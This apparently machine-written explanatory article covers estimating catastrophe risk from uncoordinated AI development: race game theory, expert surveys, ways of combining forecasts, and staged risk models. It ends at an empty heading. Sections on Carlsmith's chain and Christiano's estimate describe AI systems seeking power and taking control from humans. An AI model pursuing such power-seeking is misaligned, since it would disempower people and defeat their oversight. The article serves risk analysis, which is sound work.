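# Estimating the harm from uncoordinated AI development, and how errors in the estimate affect cooperation

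## What is being estimated, and why rivals' choices depend on it

Companies and states that compete to develop artificial intelligence (AI) may cause harms that all of them would share. A developer in a hurry does less safety work, and a bad enough failure would hurt everyone, including its rivals. Estimating the harm from uncoordinated development means judging how likely such a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how much of the likelihood comes from the competition. "Catastrophe" here means an outcome ruinous to all the developers and to outsiders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers in a race between the United States and China: being overtaken by the rival, war, and losing control of the AI, which would harm both sides.

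These estimates matter because developers act on them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research can catch up, and several rival executives voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the obstacle to this, which is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. Whether that is a good reason to keep going depends on what the firm thinks it stands to lose and what it thinks its rival believes.

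### Two developers and two games

Two developers, A and B, would both lose from a catastrophe. Each must choose between racing (developing as fast as it can and accepting less safety work) and restraint (slowing or stopping for the sake of safety). Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes their situation with payoffs. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, as that player judges it, with the risks already averaged in. The two tables below list A's payoff before B's, and at first only the ranking of the numbers matters.

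An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about being together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. Finding the equilibria shows which outcomes are stable, but not which one the friends will reach or whether either is any good.

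Here is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives them 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each would break it even while fully expecting the other to keep it.

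Now let the two highest payoffs change places:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a trust game, also known as a stag hunt or assurance game. A does best by matching its rival's choice, whether that is to hold back or to race. There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and both players prefer the first. But a developer that doubts its rival can end up racing when it would much rather not.

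Researchers disagree about which table describes AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in order to dispute it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) is a trust game between states. The usual motive for racing is that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, and they argue that this also makes the race extremely dangerous. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple version of the argument. Racing against a restrained rival is a gamble between victory and catastrophe. When catastrophe is unlikely, the gamble looks better than mutual restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above some probability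 of catastrophe, which depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with winning, it becomes a trust game. For the opposing view, the post quotes the investor and writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement would be very unstable in a tight race because breaking out of it is so easy and tempting.

Much of this dispute is about numbers. Even the prisoner's dilemma applies only if the players see some danger. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrate this. In a single round of that game, two reckless players get 2 each and two careful ones get 1 each, so both are happy to race and there is no dilemma. Game theorists call this "deadlock". Over the whole game, however, a reckless player may lose everything at the end. Two careful players then expect 59 each, and two reckless ones expect 68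 multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss. If the risk of that loss is high enough, both do better when both are careful, though a reckless player still gets more in every round.

### Total risk, added risk and one developer's own effect

To decide whether to slow down, developers need to know the added risk of racing, which is the probability of catastrophe if they race minus the probability if they coordinate. A total probability, such as a 40% chance of an AI catastrophe, doesn't give that difference. A single developer deciding for itself needs to know its own effect on risk, which is how much its racing changes the probability given what its rival does.

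Some invented probabilities of catastrophe show how far apart these can be:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 37% | 39% |
| A races | 39% | 40% |

The total risk if both race is an alarming 40%, but racing adds only 3 percentage points of it. A's own choice to race adds 1 point if B races and 2 points if B holds back. These numbers would be plausible if most of the danger came from a technical problem that a slower industry would also fail to solve. A could then fully believe the warnings and still see little use in holding back.

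The reverse pattern is just as possible. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing companies and defines catastrophe as a catastrophic failure or loss of control between the arrival of AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan starts from a 75% probability of catastrophe if all three race, a judgment taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule on how much computing power all three put into research cuts the probability to about 6%, so racing adds 69 percentage points. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the probability falls to 57%, partly because the other two slow down in response. If they had kept their old pace, Gan's formula would give about 61%, so the lone company's own effect is about 14 points, a fifth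 of the reduction from the common rule.

Gan also runs the model from a starting probability of 25%, and racing then adds 21 points. Gan describes these scenarios as illustrative, not as estimates of the real danger. Still, a total of 25% with 21 points added by racing makes a far stronger case for coordination than the invented table's total of 40% with 3 points added.

A developer's own effect on the risk can depend on its position relative to its rivals, so dividing the added risk by the number of developers does not reliably give that effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on how far the more advanced of two firms is ahead of safety. A trailing firm that races therefore adds nothing to the current risk until it takes the lead. If the firms are level and only one pauses, the risk does not fall, because it still depends on the other firm's system.

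How much risk a state adds by racing can also depend heavily on what its rival does. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner of the race has raced, and none if the winner has paused for safety. In their formula, if two states are equally capable and uncertainty about the technology is fairly low (0.1 on their scale), a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. Racing therefore adds about 12 percentage points of risk if the rival pauses, but less than 3 if the rival also races. Pausing alone does little to reduce the risk because the racing rival will probably win. This is one reason pausing can be a sensible response to a rival that pauses but a poor response to one that races.

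In the extreme case, a player's own effect on the odds of catastrophe plays no part in its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to deploy in which all players bear the cost of catastrophe equally. Each player then faces the same expected cost whichever option it chooses, so a worse catastrophe deters nobody. This result depends on the model's assumptions and does not apply where a player's own choice changes the odds.

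### The size of the harm relative to the prize

A developer's choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues set the value of winning the race safely at 1 and measure everything else against it. The harm ratio, C, is the harm a catastrophe does to one developer divided by the value to that developer of winning safely, so at C = 10 a catastrophe is ten times as bad as a safe win is good. The winner's advantage, W, is how much worse it is to lose the race safely than to win it safely. It ranges from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 0.7 the loser gets 0.3.

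C measures how bad a catastrophe would be for the developer, given what it cares about, rather than the damage to the world. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a catastrophe ends both firms' profits, and the firms care about nothing else. Such a firm has a C of zero on the scale of Roussel and colleagues, because a catastrophe reduces its payoff to zero but no lower. If the winner takes all, losing the race without a catastrophe also leaves the firm with nothing, so it has no reason to fear a catastrophe more than losing. A government that counts its citizens' lives would assign a much higher C to the same event.

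The ratio matters only in combination with the probabilities. Suppose C is 10 and both developers in the invented table are racing. A's expected loss from catastrophe is 40% of 10, or four times the value of the prize. A could remove only 1% of 10 by holding back alone, which is a tenth of the prize (plus a little for the winnings that a catastrophe would wipe out). A modest improvement in A's chance of winning outweighs that. Comparisons like this one give the numerical thresholds at which restraint becomes worthwhile.

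How much the winner's advantage matters depends on what mutual restraint means. Roussel and colleagues assume that two pausing states are still in a contest that one of them will win. Each therefore still has defeat to fear, and a large W gives both a continuing incentive to break the pause. The LessWrong post assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds. Under that assumption, how bad it would be to lose doesn't affect whether to break a mutual pause, although it is still a reason to race against a rival who is already racing. Which assumption is closer to the truth probably depends on whether the states have only slowed down or have actually stopped.

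### Five conditions for cooperation, and the beliefs behind them

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at the AI company OpenAI, contains the best-known list of factors that make restraint more likely. The paper defines cooperation as companies maintaining an acceptable level of safety work, expecting others to do the same. The companies may still compete on everything else.

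Their starting point is a table like the two above. Let *a* be a company's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it alone defects, and *d* when both defect. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the other's cooperating. Cooperation is then rational if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each of the five conditions changes one term of this inequality. High trust means a high *p*. Shared upside means that mutual cooperation is worth a lot (*a* is high). Low exposure means that a company loses little if it cooperates and the other does not (*b* is not too low). OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, notes that once the European Union allowed only lead-free solder in electronics, a manufacturer who complied had little to fear from one who did not. Low advantage means that a company gains little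 by defecting while the other cooperates (*c* is low). For example, a company gains little by making nonstandard USB connectors, because they won't fit other devices. Shared downside means that mutual defection is bad for everyone (*d* is low). The American nuclear industry set up and paid for its own safety inspectorate after the Three Mile Island accident, because the failure of one plant had hurt every company in the industry.

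In the trust game above, *a* is 4, *b* is 0, *c* is 3 and *d* is 2, and the inequality holds only if *p* is above two thirds. A must therefore be fairly confident in B before restraint is worth the risk. Improving any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction the list recommends lowers the confidence A needs to one half. Trust and better payoffs can partly substitute for each other, which is why Askell and colleagues treat the five conditions as closely connected.

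A company can misjudge all five factors. Trust is itself a belief about the rival. The other four depend partly on facts, which a law or a fine can change, but a company acts on the payoffs as it sees them, and Askell and colleagues define every expected value relative to the company's beliefs. A company that thinks racing is harmless will underestimate the shared downside and overestimate the advantage of defecting. A more cautious competitor that notices this temptation will think the careless company less likely to cooperate and expect more harm if that company gets ahead. The cautious company may therefore end up racing even if it has judged the danger correctly, because its rival has not.

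Askell and colleagues therefore put "promote accurate beliefs about the opportunities for cooperation" first among their four strategies. They want to correct the beliefs that safety and security risks can be ignored and that the parties' interests conflict more than they do, as well as an unwarranted focus on doing better than others instead of doing well. They also want companies to know that their rivals share their worries, and cite public commitments such as the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, whose many signatories pledged to avoid an arms race. They warn that hostile talk about rivals can create the distrust it describes.

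This advice is sensible, but the paper supports it with argument and has no measurements of what companies believed in 2019 or of what happened when someone corrected them. The advice also relies on the expectation that accurate beliefs will favour cooperation. They may well do so, but a company that overestimates the added risk of racing would have less reason to hold back once corrected. Askell and colleagues claim only that correcting beliefs can solve the problem when mistaken beliefs cause it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, A races even when it is certain that B will hold back, so better information about B's intentions would not change A's choice. A would hold back only if it saw the payoffs differently or someone changed them.

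## Asking experts and forecasters for a probability

Nobody can calculate a rate from past AI catastrophes, so most published probabilities are personal judgements. To collect them well, a researcher defines the outcome, sets a date by which it must occur, states the policy that respondents should assume, chooses the respondents, combines their answers, and checks how accurate their past forecasts were.

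A single probability quoted in the press usually leaves out some of these steps. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from AI researchers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50%, with no deadline in the cited statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures don't show who is most worried, because the three men answered different questions. Williams might give a much lower figure if there were a slowdown, and Hubinger stated only a lower bound.

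### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, asked large numbers of AI researchers the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, the best known of the four. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues. Each respondent saw one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

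| What respondents judged | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. None of the three versions told respondents what policy to assume.

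AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the main figures. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, heard back from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the first version of the question, the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. These are the newest results in the series, but they date from late 2024 and probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

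A common objection is that worried researchers are more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods answers this for the 2023 survey. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Stronger evidence is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the median. The mean is less reliable because a few very high answers can raise it considerably.

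Surveys of self-selected samples can produce very different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, in which the mean answer to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5% before the event. The paper attributes the gap to several factors, including who chose to attend, the addition of the word "unimpeded" to the question, and more than two years of AI progress since the 2023 survey. The data can't show how much the added word contributed.

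Experts in building AI are also not necessarily experts in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that estimates by prominent researchers range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy), and finds that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. This limited exposure might explain some of the low estimates, though in the AI Impacts data, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates that were similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of people who had not.

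### How wording moves the answers

The answers in the table above are logically inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way that AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so that outcome cannot be more likely through loss of control than through AI by any route. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave higher answers. The same happened in 2022, when the mean was 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI by any route. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

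The format of the question also affects the answer. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked people to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, compared with 14% to 19% for the three direct questions. One would expect assuming such capable machines to raise the answer, if anything, so having to leave room for good outcomes apparently lowered it.

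The way a question is asked may have much larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some of them first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of the other participants. A change of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, the effect has appeared only once, and that someone who means a minuscule chance would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. This reply is persuasive about the 5% median but less so about the lowest answers, because a respondent who writes 1% could easily mean a thousandth of that.

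Estimates that seem to differ because of wording sometimes differ because they are for different outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts in late 2025 that used the Delphi method, in which a group answers in several rounds. Unusually, the study specified a policy, business as usual. The experts judged that 18 of 24 types of risk each had more than a 10% chance of producing a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The threshold for a catastrophic outcome was, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A single very bad cyberattack could cross the financial threshold and leave most of the world's population unharmed.

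### Superforecasters and the 2026 expert panel

Researchers can ask skilled forecasters as well as AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked both in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Rose Hadshar and FRI, 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion from June to October 2022, with incentives for accuracy. FRI reported large disagreements between the domain experts and the generalist forecasters about the main risks to humanity. These disagreements persisted through months of structured argument, so a lack of time for discussion is not a good explanation for them. FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a follow-up that brought together 22 generalists and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next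 century, to find out why they disagreed.

The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. FRI's current exercise is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Catastrophe here means that AI kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, counting only people who were alive when the five years began. In the "slow" scenario AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030, and in the "rapid" one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

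| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

For a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave a probability of 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The public's figure was only 35%. So superforecasters do not always differ widely from experts or give lower probabilities than they do.

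These scenarios make the panel's answers more informative than a single total, but they have no agreed probabilities. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, said that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance by 2030. A commenter objected that this misreported the result, because the question had asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match to reality. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance might expect almost everybody to choose it if it happens and almost nobody to choose it otherwise. If the objection is right, it would be unsafe to use the 23% to weight the two columns above.

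### What track records show

Forecasts about extinction by 2100 can't be scored in time to be useful, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them. Researchers usually look instead at how accurate the same people are on questions that resolve sooner.

The record suggests that AI researchers have expected progress too late. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, by the mid-2040s. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites a collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 to show what its AI can do. If even a few of them meet those journals' standards, the forecast date was almost two decades too late.

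The researchers have also changed their minds quickly. Their 50% date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 one, as Grace and colleagues recalculated it. It moved to 2047 in 2023, and Portfolio reports a further move to 2042 in the latest results. New evidence should move a forecast, but a 13-year change in one year suggests that the earlier date had little evidence behind it. Even within one survey, the dates vary with the question. In 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away when AI Impacts asked for the year by which the probability would reach a given level, but 34 years away when it named the years and asked for the probabilities.

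Forecasters who underestimate the speed of AI progress do not necessarily underestimate its danger, but they will tend to if they believe, as the FRI panel's answers imply, that rapid progress makes catastrophe several times more likely. Raising their risk estimates to correct for this is only as reliable as their belief about how speed and danger are connected, which no short-range question has tested.

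Even a near-term question can be hard to score. In the same 2026 wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

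### Asking about a race and about coordination

Almost none of these exercises measures how much racing adds to the risk. An answer about "future AI advances" averages over the policies the respondent expects. If a respondent thinks a race is 75% likely and gives a total risk of 15%, they could believe the risk is 18% with racing and 6% with coordination, a difference of 12 percentage points, or 16% and 12%, a difference of 4.

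People who use the surveys sometimes fill this gap with an assumption. Roussel and colleagues justify the 15% risk in their model of a race partly by citing the 2023 AI Impacts results, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. But AI Impacts did not ask about racing or pausing, and some respondents may have been thinking of a danger that would remain even after a pause, whereas the model assumes there is no such danger.

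AI Impacts came closest to the subject when it asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, assuming that any change affects all projects equally. Under that assumption, a slower pace is a kind of coordinated slowdown. In the 2024 survey, 34% preferred a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. Researchers who see a substantial danger evidently do not all favor slowing everyone down. But a probability can't be derived from these answers, because preferences about pace also reflect hopes for medicine or prosperity.

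FRI's slow and rapid scenarios look like a better substitute, with a gap of 8 percentage points between them by 2100. But they don't specify why AI improves slowly or quickly. Progress might be slow despite a frantic race because the technology turned out to be hard to advance. Learning this would lower a forecaster's estimate of the danger, but the forecaster would still know little about what happens if developers deliberately hold back a technology that is easy to advance.

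Few surveys ask for both cases, for understandable reasons. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016 to compare results across years, and it already divides its sample among several versions. "Coordination" is hard to define briefly. And because the world will follow at most one of the two paths, nobody will be able to score both answers. Conditional questions are still practical. The Forecasting Research Institute tested them between 2022 and 2023 in its work on "conditional trees", in which forecasters judge how the risk would change if some earlier event occurred.

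Paul Christiano gives an estimate for one half of the comparison in his 2026 Hinton Lectures. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency, but he was speaking for himself. He thinks that if developers built AI as quickly as they could, in the easiest way they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals are in charge on Earth, as humans are now, and that people could not stop them even if they wanted to. He considers it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but his definition does not require any deaths, so his figure is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. He sees a high risk within three years but gives no separate deadline for the "coin flip" estimate.

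Christiano gives no number for the probability if developers coordinate. He hopes the actual probability is much lower than in the racing case because developers will not take the fastest route, but he expects it to remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. If coordination lowered it from 50% to 10%, racing would add 40 percentage points, and if coordination lowered it only to 40%, racing would add 10. He stresses that there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to settle the matter, and that any figure is a subjective opinion. His 50% is best read as one well-informed person's considered judgement about the racing case.

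A survey could obtain both halves from the same person with a pair of questions like this:

> **Racing.** Suppose that from January 2027 the leading American and Chinese developers all advance AI as fast as they can, and no law or agreement slows them. What is the probability that, by the end of 2046, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of some five-year period? **Coordination.** Suppose instead that from January 2027 the same developers, starting with the same AI systems, all obey a verified rule that they may take each major step only after independent evaluators judge it safe. What is the probability of the same outcome by the same date?

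Both questions should also ask respondents to assume that the policy came about for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is. Otherwise, a respondent might think that governments would agree on such a rule only after a terrifying accident, and give a high probability for the coordinated world because of the accident. Half the respondents should see the coordination question first, in case the order affects their answers. To estimate one developer's own effect on the risk, the survey would need two more questions, in which one side races and the other holds back.

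### Combining the answers

Suppose five people answer the racing question with 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Their mean is 17.2% and their median is 5%. Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The five answers correspond to odds of about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Multiplying these together and taking the fifth root gives about 0.0457. Dividing that by one plus itself, 1.0457, converts it back to a probability of about 4.4%.

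Changing one answer at a time shows what each method responds to:

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 17.2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| 60% becomes 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 17.2% | 5% | 1.1% |

If each of the five people is equally likely to have the right probability, the mean of their answers is the probability one should use. It is also the natural choice for calculating an expected loss. But the 60% answer contributes 12 of the mean's 17.2 percentage points, so most of the mean could come from one careless answer.

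The median describes the typical respondent and is little affected by careless answers at either extreme, because it does not depend on how far away the other answers are. In the example, it would still be 5% if the two most worried people were certain of disaster.

The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, which barely affects the mean. It also handles new evidence consistently, since if everyone doubles their odds, the combined odds double too. But a single answer of 0% makes the result zero, which is a serious drawback for surveys in which people round tiny chances to 0% or 1%, as AI Impacts suspects many do.

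At a harm ratio (C) of 10, a developer's expected loss is 1.7 times the value of the prize using the mean answer, and half the value of the prize using the median. A developer with no grounds for trusting one respondent over another should lean towards the mean, because the possibility that the worried respondents are right is part of the risk it faces. Good evidence that the extreme answers are noise would be a reason to move towards the median.

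When a survey asks each person for one probability under racing and another under coordination, it should subtract each person's answers before taking the median. Suppose three people give 5%, 20% and 60% for racing and, in the same order, 4%, 2% and 50% for coordination. The medians are 20% and 4%, which suggests that racing adds 16 percentage points. But the individual differences are 1, 18 and 10 points, and their median is 10. With means, the order of the steps doesn't affect the result.

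## Building a probability from stages, tests and incidents

A survey respondent can answer "5%" without showing how they got there. Forecasters can make their reasoning visible by listing the steps that would have to happen before a catastrophe, giving each step a probability, and multiplying the probabilities. People who disagree about the total can then find the step they disagree about and look for evidence on it.

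### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021) built the best-known chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, while working at the funder Open Philanthropy. He considers one type of catastrophe, in which AI systems permanently take power from almost all humans by 2070 without anyone intending it. He calls this existential because it would drastically reduce the value of the futures open to humanity, even if humans survived. He calls the systems APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) because they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, and make plans that take account of what power would let them do.

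| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
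| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each number in the middle column assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The 65% for step 4 is the chance of very costly power-seeking in a world where developers can build APS systems, want to build them, and find safe ones much harder to build than unsafe ones. Without assuming those earlier steps, the chance as estimated in 2021 was 14%. Multiplying the numbers is correct even though the steps influence one another, as long as each probability assumes the earlier steps.

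Modest changes to the probabilities of the steps change the total a lot. Raising each by a fifth, with a cap of 100%, gives a total of about 13%, and lowering each by a fifth gives about 1.3%. Errors partly cancel if a forecaster is too high on some steps and too low on others, but a generally gloomy or cheerful forecaster will tend to err in the same direction on every step. When Carlsmith used his own low and high values, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was considering at the time.

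In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps' probabilities he changed.

Carlsmith discusses several ways a chain can mislead. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. By step 5, for example, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and people's responses to the early warnings have failed, so a forecaster who pictures something like today's world will probably set that step's probability too low. Adding steps can also lower the final probability, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%, even if the extra six only divide the same events more finely. Carlsmith therefore tried a version with three steps (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, though he admits he was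 by then used to thinking in terms of the original six.

A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, for instance if developers deployed a dangerous system that didn't even look attractive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out disasters in which people use AI to seize power for themselves, so his total is lower than the overall risk from AI.

One of his reasons for the 65% at step 4 is that less responsible developers will use risky systems and pressure others to do the same or get left behind. His total therefore includes the added risk of racing but, like the survey answers, doesn't separate it out.

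### Counting the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) begin instead with four things that could save humanity. The science may prove too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. Humanity may ban the research. Powerful AI may have goals that stop it from destroying people (alignment). Or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the paper multiplies the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on.

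If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. It falls to 0.01% if each chance is 90%, and rises to about 66% if each is 10%. These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's because they cover a few thousand years and because "destruction" here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

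Cappelen and colleagues support their view that the risk is at least 5% with a short calculation. If the chance that a scientific barrier or a ban stops powerful AI is at most 80%, there is at least a 20% chance that somebody builds it. To keep the total risk below 5%, alignment or oversight must then be at least 75% likely to work. They consider this a strong commitment, given the obstacles they describe. Someone who thinks alignment research is going well might find 75% easy to accept, so for them the calculation mostly shows which belief they need to defend.

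The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that humanity might survive in a way not on the list, which would make the result an upper bound. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that the true figure is far lower. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a better party. The comparison is not very reassuring, because we know the usual reasons for missing a party from experience and have no experience of a civilisation living alongside AI that could destroy it.

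### Safeguards that fail together

Several safeguards protect people much better than one only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this to AI safety research, where no single technique is dependable enough, so developers need to combine several.

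Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that the four survival stories are connected in this way. The best way to oversee a very powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if the other AI is aligned. Suppose half of oversight's 50% chance of success depends on aligned AI. Oversight then has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, which raises the overall probability of destruction from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third of oversight's chance depends on aligned AI and another third on a successful ban, the overall probability becomes 10.4%.

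Grossi accepts the formula, which already uses conditional probabilities, but objects to how people fill it in. Someone who assigns 50% to oversight may not have pictured a world in which alignment has already failed, a difficulty Carlsmith also describes. Grossi gets his own numbers by splitting probabilities equally wherever he has no information, a rule he admits is controversial. His numbers are better evidence of the error's direction than of its size.

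Grossi's other objection concerns survival stories that nobody has thought of. If "something else saves us" gets a 50% chance, the risk halves from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If that category instead contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many such stories there are, so Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for a number or even a range. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a forecaster can have reasons to think that rescue by an unknown route is unlikely. But an estimate from this model does depend on that judgement, so the forecaster should state it.

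Grossi also points out that trying one safeguard can weaken another. In his example, an AI accident leads to an attempted ban, and research loses its funding. Someone builds powerful AI anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself, and the methods for overseeing it are out of date. He thinks something similar happened after the big nuclear accidents, when countries stopped developing safer reactors and kept running the old ones. Developers considering restraint could therefore end up worse off than the chain suggests if a slowdown later collapses, particularly if safety research stopped as well.

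### What a test or an incident can change

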